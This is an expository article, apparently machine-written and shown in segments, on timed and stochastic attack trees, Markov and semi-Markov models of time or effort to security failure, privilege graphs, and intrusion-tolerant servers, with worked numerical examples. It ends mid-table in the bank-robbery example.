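# Timed and stochastic attack trees: computing how long an attack takes with Markov chains and priced timed automata

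## Attack trees, attack time and the models that compute it

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal, the root, into subgoals and finally into single actions, called leaves or basic attack steps. The analyst stops at these actions because each is simple enough to be given a number, such as a price or a chance of success. Security engineers draw attack trees to list the ways into a system and decide which deserve attention first. Most attack trees do not represent time, but timed and stochastic attack trees give every leaf a duration, often a random one. Software then computes the time to compromise, which is the time from the start of an attack until the attacker reaches the root.

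Attack trees came out of safety engineering, where engineers had used fault trees since the 1960s to trace breakdowns to their causes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) dates the first security version to 1991, when a researcher named Weiss drew a "threat logic tree" for gaining administrator privileges on a Unix machine. The name "attack tree" appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though most people credit the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who described the idea in a programmers' magazine a year later.

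### Trees without a clock

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses opening a safe as an example. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for someone to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so they are children of an OR gate. To overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those two steps are children of an AND gate, which needs all of its children.

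Once the leaves have values, each gate's value can be computed from its children. An OR gate costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND gate costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the safe's owner pays the person who knows the combination enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost at the root rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs is then cheaper than bribing. Making one attack more expensive can raise the minimum cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack.

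*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formalizes this arithmetic. It defines an attack as a bag of leaves, in which repeats count but order does not, and a tree as a set of such bags. An analyst may compute a value from the bottom up if grouping and order don't affect the result of either the AND rule or the OR rule, and if AND distributes over OR. The cost of the cheapest attack meets these conditions. For example, 3 + min(4, 5) equals min(3 + 4, 3 + 5). The cost of defending against every attack is not distributive in this way, because the OR rule adds (the defender must block each alternative) and the AND rule takes the minimum (blocking one step is enough). With every cost set to 1, min(1, 1 + 1) is 1, but min(1, 1) + min(1, 1) is 2.

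Mauw and Oostdijk's example attack tree is about getting a free lunch, and one of its attacks is to order a meal and then run. Their formal model represents this attack as a bag (multiset) of two leaves, "order" and "run". Running first and ordering afterwards therefore counts as the same attack, even though it would not get the attacker a free meal. Mauw and Oostdijk state that they leave out the sequence of steps on purpose.

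*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example in which bottom-up calculation overestimates the cost of the cheapest attack. To enter an office, an intruder must pass a turnstile AND get through a secured door. The intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard ($30) or using a forged badge ($100), and can get through the door by following an employee ($80) or using a forged badge. Bottom-up calculation adds the cheapest option at each barrier and gives $30 + $80 = $110. But the same badge opens both, so its cost should be counted only once, and the cheapest attack costs $100.

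If forging the badge takes three weeks, while tricking the guard and slipping in behind an employee takes 15 minutes, the cheapest attack is also by far the slowest. A company that reissues its badges every two weeks would then stop the cheapest attack but not the $110 one. Neither figure at the root reflects these durations.

A probability at the root has the same gap, because it doesn't specify by when the attack succeeds. In *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (2014), Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues observed that earlier analyses computed only the chance that an attack eventually succeeds. They also hold that any system falls if the attacker has long enough. Taken literally, that makes the eventual probability 1 for every system, so it can't be used to rank them. Schneier had opened his article by asking "Secure for how long?", but his tree has no rule for answering that question.

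### What each gate does to time

Modelling time requires a third gate, SEQ, which many authors write as SAND, for sequential AND. It requires all its children in order, with each step starting when the previous one ends. Kordy and colleagues trace an ordered AND to Çamtepe and Yener's 2006 work on intrusion detection. In the same year, McQueen and colleagues published compromise graphs, which assign an estimated time to each phase of an attack. In 2010, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou adapted a reliability method that places small random processes at the leaves and activates one part of the tree when another finishes. Arnold and colleagues then attached a full probability distribution to every leaf and propagated these distributions up to the root.

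With fixed durations the rules are short. Take two steps, one of two days and one of four.

| Gate | Rule for time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AND, steps run in parallel | longest child | 4 days |
| OR, steps run in parallel | shortest child | 2 days |
| SEQ | sum of children | 6 days |

In their survey of formal methods, *Beyond 2014*, Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) also calculate attack time as the maximum of the steps' times for AND and their sum for SEQ. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, point out that the two gates behave identically for cost or skill, so an analyst needs to know the order of the steps to calculate an attack's time but not its cost.

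Real steps do not take a fixed time, so let F₁(t) be the probability that the attacker has finished the first step by time t, and F₂(t) the same for the second. If the two durations are independent:

- AND: F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t)
- OR: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t))

The first line holds because the later of two steps has finished by time t exactly when both have. The second holds because an OR gate is unfinished at time t only if both steps are. Suppose that after four days the first step has finished with probability 0.865 and the second with probability 0.632. The AND gate has then finished with probability 0.865 × 0.632 = 0.547, and the OR gate with probability 1 − 0.135 × 0.368 = 0.950.

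For SEQ those two numbers are not enough. The attacker may finish one step early and the other late, and the calculation has to add up every way of splitting the four days:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ F₁(t − x) f₂(x) dx

Here f₂ is the density of the second duration, the slope of F₂. (Arnold and colleagues print F₂ itself in that place, which is a slip.)

The AND and OR formulas are the ones that untimed trees already used for probabilities. Arnold and colleagues prove that in a tree without SEQ gates, an analyst can pick a moment t, label each leaf with its probability of being finished by t, and run the untimed calculation to get exactly the timed answer for t. An ordinary probability tree can therefore be a snapshot of a timed one, provided that all its leaf probabilities refer to the same moment, though analysts often don't record which moment that is.

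The OR rule assumes that the attacker starts every alternative at once and stops at the first success. A burglar working alone picks one route, so the attack takes as long as that route takes. The rules also assume that the durations are independent, which is doubtful because a skilled attacker tends to be quick at everything. If the durations rise and fall together, the AND formula understates the chance of an early success and the OR formula overstates it.

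Shared steps cause a different kind of error. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give a tree in which the attacker must do a before b and also b before c, where a, b and c take 2, 3 and 4 units of time and b is a single action that counts for both branches. The bottom-up rule calculates the time for each branch separately and takes the longer, which gives max(2 + 3, 3 + 4) = 7. But the only attack that works is a, then b, then c, which takes 9. The rule therefore makes the system look weaker than it is. They avoid this error by passing the whole tree to an optimisation program.

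In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) complain that the nodes of published trees stand for actions, situations, events and even objects, sometimes all in one diagram. They start from a small tree for stealing a PIN, in which either the attacker takes the victim's notebook, or the attacker intercepts transactions AND the bank's messages rely on weak encryption. That last leaf is a fact about the system, so it is true or false and has no duration. Mixing node types this way may do little harm in a cost tree, but it is a problem for anyone who has to give every leaf a mean time, such as four days.

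### Exponential durations and memory

The most common choice for a random duration is the exponential distribution, for which

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the step finishes now, given that it has not finished yet. For an exponential duration, the rate is constant and the mean is 1/λ. Both steps in the example above have exponential durations. The first has a mean of two days and a rate of 0.5 per day, and the second has a mean of four days and a rate of 0.25 per day. At t = 4 days, the formula gives 0.865 for the first step and 0.632 for the second.

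With these distributions, the SEQ integral gives a probability of 0.400 that both steps are finished by day four. An analyst who used an AND gate instead, because the software had no SEQ gate, would have reported 0.547.

The averages for AND and OR also shift. The mean time for SEQ is 6 days, as the fixed-duration rule suggests. For AND it is 4.67 days, longer than the slower step's mean of 4, because the usually quicker step sometimes finishes last. For OR it is 1.33 days, shorter than the quicker step's mean. A defender who uses average durations in the fixed-duration rules will therefore make the dangerous error of overestimating how long an attacker with several parallel routes needs.

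A constant rate has an odd consequence. Suppose the step has already lasted s days. The chance that it lasts at least t more is

e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt)

and s has dropped out. The time already spent makes no difference to the time still to come. Durations with this property are memoryless, and in continuous time only the exponential distribution has it. An attacker ten days into a step with a mean of four days still has, on average, four days to go.

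The memoryless assumption is reasonable for some steps. An attacker waiting for someone to open a malicious email doesn't get closer to success with each day that passes. But the assumption is false for steps where progress accumulates, since a thief who has drilled through nine tenths of a safe door is nearly done. The exponential distribution also gives a 9.5% chance that a step takes less than a tenth of its mean time, which is unrealistic for drilling.

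Analysts use the exponential distribution mostly because they don't know the true one. Arnold and colleagues suggest asking an expert for the mean duration and using the exponential distribution with that mean, because it has the highest entropy of all distributions of positive durations with a given mean, i.e. it assumes the least beyond the mean itself. This is a fair reason to make it the default, but it isn't evidence about attackers.

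Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) still use the default exponential distribution for attack steps, because they do not model particular attackers or the duration of an attack. Their toolchain, described in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, generates and analyses combined attack and fault trees for systems such as drones. Its input is a public score that, as they describe it, estimates the probability that someone exploits a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. Under the exponential assumption, a 50% chance within a year converts to a rate of 0.69 per year. But the score covers exploitation by anyone, anywhere, so the resulting rate does not measure how long one attacker needs against one drone, however precise it looks.

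### Chains, clocks and model checkers

Memorylessness is useful because the model only has to record where the attack is now. A continuous-time Markov chain is a set of states with memoryless jumps between them at fixed rates. Two steps in sequence need three states: outside, inside and compromised. An attacker moves from outside to inside at a rate of 0.5 per day, and from inside to compromised at 0.25 per day. The software computes the probability of being in each state over time. On day four, the attacker has a 13.5% chance of being outside, a 46.5% chance of being inside and a 40.0% chance of having reached the compromised state, which matches the SEQ result without the integral. The time such a chain takes to reach its final state has a phase-type distribution, which can approximate durations that are not exponential.

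The drawback is the number of states. Two parallel steps need four states (neither finished, only the first, only the second, both), and each further parallel step doubles the number, so twenty steps need more than a million.

*Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (Arcile and André, 2022) defines a timed automaton as a graph of locations with clocks that all run at the same speed. An edge can have a guard, which is a condition on when the automaton may take it, and a location can have an invariant, which is a condition on how long the automaton may stay there. Edges can also reset clocks to zero.

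A timed automaton can model the same three states with a clock x, measured in days. The attacker can move from outside to inside once x reaches 1 and must do so by the time x reaches 3. This move resets x. The attacker can then move from inside to the last state once x reaches 2 and must do so by the time it reaches 6. Any delay within these limits is allowed, with no probabilities attached, so the whole attack takes between 3 and 9 days. The automaton can express hard time limits, which a simple chain of exponential jumps cannot. For example, if the defender changes all passwords on day five, a second clock that is never reset can disable the last edge from then on.

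Model checking uses software to explore all the behaviours of a model and answer a precise question about it. For example, a model checker such as UPPAAL, the tool that appears most often in Arcile and André's survey, can check whether this three-location automaton can reach "compromised" within five days. It finds that the automaton can, and prints a run that does it: wait one day, move, wait two days, move. For any limit under three days, the result is no, and that result covers every possible run. Clocks take infinitely many values, so the tool groups together values that cannot lead to different outcomes. There can still be too many cases for any computer to handle.

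Statistical model checking samples random runs of the model instead of exploring all its possible behaviour. The software counts the successful runs and reports an estimated probability with a stated confidence. About 9,600 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however large the model is. However, someone must supply a probability distribution for every delay and every choice.

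The choice of model depends on what the defender wants to know. A Markov chain is the natural tool for computing the probability of compromise by a given date. It contains no decisions, so the attacker's preferences are already built into its rates. Analysts use a priced timed automaton to find the least an attacker must spend to succeed before a deadline. Waiting and taking transitions both add to the cost, and the model checker searches for the run with the lowest total. This search in effect assumes an attacker who knows the whole tree and makes no mistakes.

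Real attackers make bad choices, fail and try again. *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees*, by Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, describes real attacks as time-dependent, highly uncertain and dependent on the attacker. A stochastic timed automaton can represent these properties, which plain attack-defence trees leave out. Its delays and choices are random, and a separate part of the model, the attacker profile, specifies how a given attacker picks the next step and how much money they can spend. Statistical model checking then estimates how well such an attacker does.

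Answers from different models cannot be compared directly. The automaton above gives a minimum of three days and the chain gives a mean of six days, and both could be fair descriptions of the same burglary.

Time matters when the target of an attack is an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a complete copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. For the largest models the file is very big, so a thief who has broken in still needs time to copy it out, and meanwhile a defender can notice the traffic and cut the connection. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga mention that security teams care about the difference between the time of the fastest viable attack and their own average response time. The size of the file sets a minimum for the first of these times. An exponential leaf would model the copying step wrongly because it allows a copy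 to finish almost at once, whereas a guard on a clock can enforce the minimum. A tree with only costs at its leaves omits the copying time, even though this may be the defender's last chance to stop the theft.

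## A monitored Unix site and an intrusion-tolerant server: mean effort to security failure

Reliability engineers describe a pump or a program by its mean time to failure, the average time it runs before it breaks. In the early 1990s computer security had no such figure. The US Defense Department's Orange Book graded systems by the safeguards their designers had built in. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that a higher grade doesn't show that a system resists attacks better in use. They proposed treating a security breach as a kind of failure, so that the mathematics of reliability could apply to security.

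### Effort in place of time

Time poses a problem for this borrowing from reliability engineering. A weak system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach, so its time to breach depends on how many people want to break in as well as on how hard it is. Reliability engineers know a milder form of this problem. They rate a nuclear reactor's protection system by its chance of failing each time the reactor needs it, because the number of times it is needed does not measure its quality.

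Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which combines money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also covers attacks for which time is a poor measure. A bribe takes a moment, and its chance of success depends on its size. Someone who plants a Trojan horse (harmful code hidden in a program that looks harmless) during a system's development does nearly all the work before the system is finished.

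Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach, and let f(e) be its density. The two basic quantities are

R(e) = P(E > e) and h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

R(e) is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The hazard h(e) is the probability per unit of effort that the system is breached at effort e, given that it has survived up to that point. The mean effort to security failure is the average of E. To estimate when a breach will happen, the owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will expend each month. Littlewood and colleagues left that problem aside because the answer varies so much between environments.

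Littlewood and colleagues were also unsure whether E could have an exponential distribution, which requires a constant hazard. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as the good ideas run out, but attackers also learn from their failures, which should make it rise. These effects might cancel, or the hazard might look roughly constant to an owner who faces a long series of attackers, each making a small attempt. The researchers wanted experiments to settle the question.

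Their other doubt, that some attackers might never get in however much effort they made, is a bigger problem for a mean. If one attack in ten can never succeed, the mean effort is infinite, even if the other nine succeed within a day. Later models avoid this by counting only attackers who keep going until they succeed.

### Privilege graphs

Calculating a mean for an actual computer requires a list of the ways into it. In *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996), Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche used a privilege graph for this. Each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user's account. An arrow from X to Y means that anyone who holds X has a way to obtain Y.

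Some arrows represent flaws, such as a password that X can guess. Others come from useful features. On Unix, a user can list other accounts in a file called .rhosts, and the owners of those accounts can log in as that user without a password. This is safer than sharing the password, but it can also give access to people the user never listed. If Anna lists Ben and Ben lists Carl, Carl can reach Anna's files by logging in as Ben first, even though Anna never trusted Carl.

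An arrow corresponds to a leaf in an attack tree, and each path from the attacker's node to the target is a sequence of such leaves. The graph's practical advantage is that software can draw it by scanning the machine, whereas an analyst has to think up a tree. But the arrows may form loops, and Kordy and colleagues observe that models with loops commonly produce an unmanageable number of states, a problem that trees mostly avoid.

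Dacier and colleagues compare the attacker to someone in a maze who can see the doors of every room entered so far but has no map. The attacker breaks each lock at a constant rate specific to that lock. They wanted any measure of security to improve when the paths to the target get longer, worsen when there are more paths, and depend mainly on the shortest one.

In the worked example, an ordinary user can attack an account called F directly, which takes a week on average. But the mean over the whole graph is only 0.31 weeks, mostly because of a route through five other accounts. An administrator who looked only at the direct attack would overestimate the mean time more than threefold.

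### Calculating the mean, and an attacker who forgets

Suppose that the attacker is in state k and can move to each state i at rate λₖᵢ. With exponential durations, the chance per unit of time that some step finishes is the sum of the rates, so the mean wait in state k is

Eₖ = 1 / Σᵢ λₖᵢ

The probability that the step to state i finishes first is that step's share of the total rate:

Pₖᵢ = λₖᵢ × Eₖ

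Because the durations are memoryless, the mean time still needed after the move is the mean for an attacker who starts in state i. Writing M for these means gives

Mₖ = Eₖ + Σᵢ Pₖᵢ × Mᵢ

with M = 0 at the target. The analyst works back from the target one state at a time, or solves all the equations together if there are loops. For a single path the formula reduces to the SEQ rule. If the rates are per unit of effort, the same equations give the mean effort to security failure.

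The equations don't specify which steps the attacker can take in each state. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, compare two assumptions. Under "total memory", the attacker keeps every option found so far, including those that start from earlier accounts. Under "memoryless", the attacker considers only steps that start from the newest account. The name "memoryless" is confusing because step durations are memoryless under both assumptions, so "forgetful" describes this attacker better.

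The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a system has one direct route to the target, which an attacker completes at a rate of 0.05 per day, or in 20 days on average. A user's mistake then opens a detour through an intermediate account. The attacker can reach that account at a rate of 0.2 per day, but can reach the target from there at only 0.01 per day, which takes another 100 days on average.

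At the start the rates add up to 0.25 per day, so the mean wait is four days. The probability that the attacker enters the detour before the direct route succeeds is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. From then on the two attackers differ:

- The forgetful attacker drops the direct route and needs 4 + 0.8 × 100 = 84 days on average.
- The attacker with total memory pursues both routes at a combined rate of 0.06 per day, which takes 16.7 days on average, and so needs 4 + 0.8 × 16.7 = 17.3 days in all.

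By the figures for the forgetful attacker, the user's mistake makes the system more than four times as secure. Measured security rises like this whenever the rest of the detour takes longer on average than the direct route takes from the start.

An attacker with total memory works on all the open routes and arrives by whichever finishes first, so an extra route can make the arrival earlier but never later. For the same reason, this attacker's mean effort to security failure is never greater than that of the shortest path alone.

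Ortalo and colleagues say they lack the data to decide whether the forgetful attacker is realistic. An intruder who has just taken over an account may well continue from there and neglect an earlier idea, but a defender would be unwise to rely on that.

The attacker with total memory is odd in a different way. The formula, like the OR rule for parallel steps, lets this attacker work on every open step at once, each at full speed. This is reasonable for Trojan horses, which an attacker can plant in several places and leave until someone runs one, but wrong for work that takes the attacker's own time. Someone who splits a day between two equally hard passwords works on each at half speed, and with exponential durations the mean total effort is the same as for one password alone. So the rule that every new route lowers the mean suits waiting time much better than effort, even though the measure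 is supposed to count effort.

### Thirteen months at a Unix site

Ortalo and colleagues tried the method on a site with more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users, who shared one file system. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their software scanned the file system every day for 13 common kinds of weakness. It ran a password-cracking program with a standard dictionary, and looked for files that the wrong people could alter, such as .rhosts files and the scripts that run when a user logs in. The scans produced 385 privilege graphs, one a day. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999), extends the monitoring to nearly two years.

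The attacker in the model was any registered user. The study considered two targets separately: the root account, which controls the whole system, and the group of system administrators, including the data they shared. The site held no critical information, and its users tolerated many weaknesses for convenience. The researchers didn't ask anyone to fix these weaknesses because they wanted to see how the measures changed without their intervention.

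Ortalo and colleagues assigned each weakness one of four success rates: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per unit of effort. The mean effort for a single step therefore ranged from 10 to 10,000 units, but nobody defined the unit. They call their assignment of levels "rather arbitrary", but defend it by saying they wanted to test how the measures behaved rather than to rate the site. The absolute values therefore mean very little, and only changes in them are informative.

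| Date | Change | Target | Number of paths | Mean, forgetful attacker | Mean, total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Aug 1995 | Nearly 600 users gain a way to attack one account | Administrators | +3,445 | +108% | not computable |
| 14 Sept 1995 | One user's home directory becomes writable | Root | +2 | −2% | −6% |
| 18 Oct 1995 | Another user's .rhosts file becomes writable | Root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
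| 18 Oct 1995 | The same .rhosts file | Administrators | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| 19 Apr 1996 | The home directory from September becomes writable again | Root | +3 | +16% | about 0 |
| 30 May 1996 | Most direct attacks on root stop working | Root | −22 | +292% | +740% |

The .rhosts file is a real case of the detour example. A careless permission on one day made root easier to reach for both kinds of attacker, but the forgetful attacker took longer to reach the administrators' group, while the other attacker got there faster.

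When a user's home directory became writable in September, the forgetful attacker's mean effort fell slightly, but when the same user repeated the mistake in April, it rose by 16%. On 21 March, several direct attacks on root had become possible for everyone, which cut the mean by 98% for both kinds of attacker. After that, going through the home directory was a detour that only added to the forgetful attacker's effort. The total-memory attacker's mean hardly changed in April, because the direct attacks already determined almost all of it.

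Both measures performed worst in August. A wrong permission on one important startup file gave almost everyone at the site a new path to the administrators' data. The forgetful attacker's mean doubled, which an administrator could have misread as an improvement in security. The total-memory mean should have fallen, but the software couldn't compute it. The chain for a total-memory attacker needs a state for every combination of accounts the attacker might hold, and thousands of new paths created far too many combinations. This is why the total-memory curve for the administrators' group has very large gaps.

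Ortalo and colleagues still found the total-memory measure the most plausible, and wanted a faster algorithm for it. They accepted the forgetful-attacker measure as a fallback, provided an administrator investigates every large rise or fall. They thought less of the simpler measures. The length of the shortest path changed only three times in 13 months across both targets, so it was of little use for daily monitoring. The number of paths changed constantly, often when nothing important had happened, and sometimes barely changed when something important had. A plain count of weaknesses had the same fault, since it ignored where a new weakness lay relative to the target.

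Real attacks were too rare to compare with the computed means, and the researchers doubted that a hired team of attackers would behave like real ones. They therefore checked whether each measure moved as they expected when a weakness appeared or disappeared. The total-memory mean fell every time security got worse, but this is mathematically certain when a single new weakness appears, whatever the rates and whoever the attackers are. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an intruder at this site would have needed anything like the computed effort. It does show that software can build the graphs daily, that the memoryless measure misleads on an ordinary site, and that the better total-memory measure often takes too much computation.

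A defender can still use the total-memory figure to see that a change has weakened security, and can use the list of changed arrows to find whose file to fix. Ranking two weaknesses by their percentages is riskier, because these depend on the arbitrary rates. Ortalo and Deswarte also applied the method to a medium-size bank agency in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*.

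### A server that fights back

In a privilege graph, nobody responds while the attacker moves from account to account. An intrusion-tolerant system is one whose designers assume that some attacks will get in, and who build it to keep working or to limit the damage. SITAR, a project with funding from the US military research agency DARPA, aimed to protect network services assembled from off-the-shelf software in this way. For it, Goseva-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues, in *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model*, drew a diagram with nine states:

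- good, vulnerable and under active attack, the usual order in which trouble develops;
- masked compromise, where spare copies hide the damage and the service continues normally;
- undetected compromise, where nobody has noticed;
- triage, where the system has noticed and is choosing a response;
- degraded service, where only essential functions run;
- fail-secure, where the system shuts itself down to protect its data;
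- failed, where the responses haven't worked and the system raises an alarm.

One of their cases is a sample file that Microsoft shipped with its web server IIS 4.0. By putting two dots in a web address, anyone with a browser could make this file display any text file on the machine, including stored credit card numbers. An attacker who sends such an address moves the server from the good state to the vulnerable state. If a filter rejects the two dots, the server returns to the good state. Otherwise, the attack begins. If the server detects the attack, it can block access to other directories, reduce its services or shut down. The diagram for this flaw has no masked state because spare copies, which can replace a corrupted file, can't undo the disclosure of a stolen one.

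Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004) turned this kind of diagram into a semi-Markov model, a chain of states in which the time spent in each may follow any distribution. The model has two parts. The first, called the embedded chain, ignores time and contains only the probabilities of which state comes next. The second gives the length of each stay. Madan and colleagues first let the system fail and recover indefinitely, which yields the share of time for which it is available. They then make the failure states absorbing, so that the system can't leave them, and calculate the mean time to security failure:

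mean time = Σᵢ Vᵢ × hᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the expected number of visits to state i before failure, which comes from the embedded chain, and hᵢ is the mean stay per visit. The absorbing chain also gives the probability of ending in each kind of failure.

Carnì, Cerra and Grimaldi (2010), in *An Approach to Measure the Operational Security of Intrusion Tolerant Systems*, use nearly the same states and give enough inputs to follow the calculation. They count undetected compromise and fail-secure shutdown as failures. In their well-protected system, each round begins in the good state. An attacker finds a vulnerability with probability 0.5 and then exploits it with probability 0.4, so 20% of rounds reach the attack state. Of those attacks, 20% go undetected (4% of all rounds). The rest (16% of all rounds) go to triage, and 40% of these end in a shutdown (6.4% of all rounds). All other rounds return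 to the good state.

A round therefore ends in failure with probability 0.04 + 0.064 = 0.104, and the system lasts 1 / 0.104 = 9.6 rounds on average. A round takes 97.8 time units on average, of which the system spends 60 in the good state. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average time per round gives a mean time to security failure of 941 units. In the table below, the mean times are Carnì and colleagues' results, and the other rows follow from their inputs.

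| Protection | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a round ends in failure | 10% | 34% | 68% |
| Mean length of a round | 98 | 113 | 171 |
| Mean time to security failure | 941 | 335 | 253 |
| Share of that time in the good state | 61% | 27% | 6% |
| Share of failures that nobody detects | 38% | 63% | 74% |

Carnì and colleagues chose illustrative inputs to represent three levels of protection, so the means come out in the expected order. The poorly protected system lasts 253 units on average but spends only about 15 of them in the good state. For nearly all the rest it is vulnerable, under attack or responding to an attack, and the formula counts this as time before failure.

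Slower detection can therefore increase the mean time to security failure. In the well-protected system, it rises from 941 to 1,037 if the mean stay in the attack state rises from 30 units to 80 and nothing else changes. The formula gives the same result whether the attacker or the detection has become slower, although the first is good for the defender and the second is bad.

The choice of failure states matters even more. A deliberate shutdown is a failure for a customer who needs the service but a success for someone whose records are on the server. If operators restart the server after each shutdown and only undetected compromise counts as failure, the mean becomes 2,478 units for the well-protected system and 364 for the poorly protected one. The ratio of the two means rises from less than four to almost seven. Anyone who quotes a mean time to security failure should say which states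 count as failure and preferably give the probability of each.

An analyst modelling a real system also has to find a source for the probabilities. Madan and Trivedi (2004) use sensitivity analysis to see how much errors in the inputs change the result. This shows which inputs deserve more care, but not what their values are.

### Early break-ins behind a long mean

A system with a long mean time to compromise can still have a high chance of being compromised early. Even in the simplest case, where the attack is a single exponentially distributed step with a mean of 20 days, 22% of attacks succeed within five days and 63% within 20.

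The gap can be wider when there are several routes. The forgetful attacker of the earlier example needs 84 days on average. An exponential duration with that mean would give a 5.8% chance of success within five days, but the true chance is 16%, because some attackers take the direct route before they find the detour. Half of all attacks are over by day 51. Four in five attackers enter the detour and then need another 100 days on average, which raises the mean. The new weakness more than quadrupled the mean, but it reduced the chance of a break-in within five days only from 22% to 16%.

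The well-protected server's mean is also a poor guide to early failures. It is 941 units, but one system in ten fails in the first round, after about 160 units on average.

A semi-Markov model does not solve this problem by itself either. With the transition probabilities fixed, the mean time to failure depends only on the average length of each stay, not on the shape of the distributions. Carnì and colleagues use the Weibull distribution so that the failure rate can rise or fall over time, but any other distribution with the same averages would give the same mean. To find the chance of compromise by a given day, an analyst needs the whole distribution of the time to failure. *Quantitative Security Evaluation of Intrusion Tolerant Systems with Markovian Arrivals*, by Zheng, Okamura and colleagues, derives this distribution in transformed form for servers built from virtual machines.

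The shape of the time distribution also matters when a defender must decide how long to wait. Uemura and Dohi's *Analysis of an intrusion tolerant database system via semi-Markov processes* models a database whose automatic detector searches for damage until staff take over manually. They look for the takeover time that keeps the data clean for the largest share of the time. If the detector finds intrusions at a constant rate, the best policy is to take over immediately or never, because detection is then memoryless and the time already spent searching does not change the expected time remaining.

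In the numerical example, detection times follow a Weibull distribution with a detection rate that falls steeply over time. About 63% of detections come within 1/120 of the mean time, and only 7% take longer than the mean. A detector that has raised no alarm for a while will probably go much longer without raising one, and there can be a specific time when staff should step in. Choosing that time well raised the share of time with clean data by 2.8% to 35.5%, depending on the other inputs.

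## A bank robbery and a stolen exam: computing the distribution of attack time

Arnold and colleagues compute the whole distribution of an attack tree's time to compromise, not only its mean. They represent each leaf by a small Markov chain and combine the chains gate by gate until a single chain represents the whole tree. Their first example, a bank robbery with five leaves, is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that one probability in their paper is about twice what it should be.

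### Acyclic phase-type distributions

A phase-type distribution describes how long a Markov chain takes to reach its final state. The states before the final one are called phases. If the chain can never return to a phase it has left, the distribution is acyclic. The exponential distribution has one phase. An Erlang distribution, written erl(k, λ), has k phases in a row, each with rate λ, so its mean is k/λ.

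Extra phases make very short durations rarer. The chance of taking less than a tenth of the mean time is 9.5% with one phase, 1.8% with two and about one in nine million with ten. An Erlang distribution with many phases is therefore close to a fixed delay.

This is why acyclic phase-type distributions can approximate any positive duration. An analyst can imitate any distribution with a random choice among many fixed delays, then replace each delay with a row of short phases. Pulungan and Hermanns cite the general theorem in *A Construction and Minimization Service for Continuous Probability Distributions*. But the approximation can take many phases. The standard deviation of an Erlang duration with k phases is its mean divided by √k, so reducing it to 10% of the mean takes 100 phases. However many phases the analyst adds, the chain still has a tiny chance of finishing almost at once.

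The probability that the chain has finished by time t is

F(t) = 1 − α · exp(At) · **1**

Here α is the row of probabilities of starting in each phase, and **1** is a column of ones. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix A are the rates of jumping from one phase to another. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that phase, including jumps to the final state. The matrix exponential exp(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2 + …, where I is the identity matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a chain starting in phase i is in phase j at time t. So α · exp(At) lists the probabilities of being in each phase at time t, and multiplying by **1** adds them up. Subtracting this total from 1 gives the probability that the attack is over by time t.

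### The bank tree, gate by gate

The robbers must break into the bank, open the safe and escape, in that order. They can open the safe either by cutting it or by both finding the key and getting the combination from an employee. Arnold and colleagues give no unit of time for this tree, so we treat its times as hours.

| Step | Distribution | Mean time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | exp(1) | 1 |
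| Find the key | exp(2) | 0.5 |
| Get the combination | exp(1) | 1 |
| Cut the safe open | erl(2, 3) | 0.67 |
| Escape | exp(5) | 0.2 |

The AND gate for the key and the combination needs three phases: the robbers have neither, only the key, or only the combination. Its matrix A is

| | Neither | Key only | Combination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Key only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Combination only | 0 | 0 | −2 |

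After one hour of work on the safe, the robbers have neither the key nor the combination with probability 0.050, only the key with probability 0.318, and only the combination with probability 0.086. These add up to 0.453, so they can unlock the safe with probability 0.547. Multiplying the leaf probabilities, 0.865 for the key and 0.632 for the combination, gives the same number.

The OR gate adds cutting, which has two phases. The combined chain needs a phase for each combination of progress in unlocking and progress in cutting, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 phases. Two chains can run side by side as one larger chain because the phases are memoryless, so there is no need to record how long the robbers have spent in each one.

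The method of the previous section, working back from the target one state at a time, gives the mean number of hours until the safe opens:

| What the robbers have found | No cutting phase finished | One cutting phase finished |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.508 | 0.283 |
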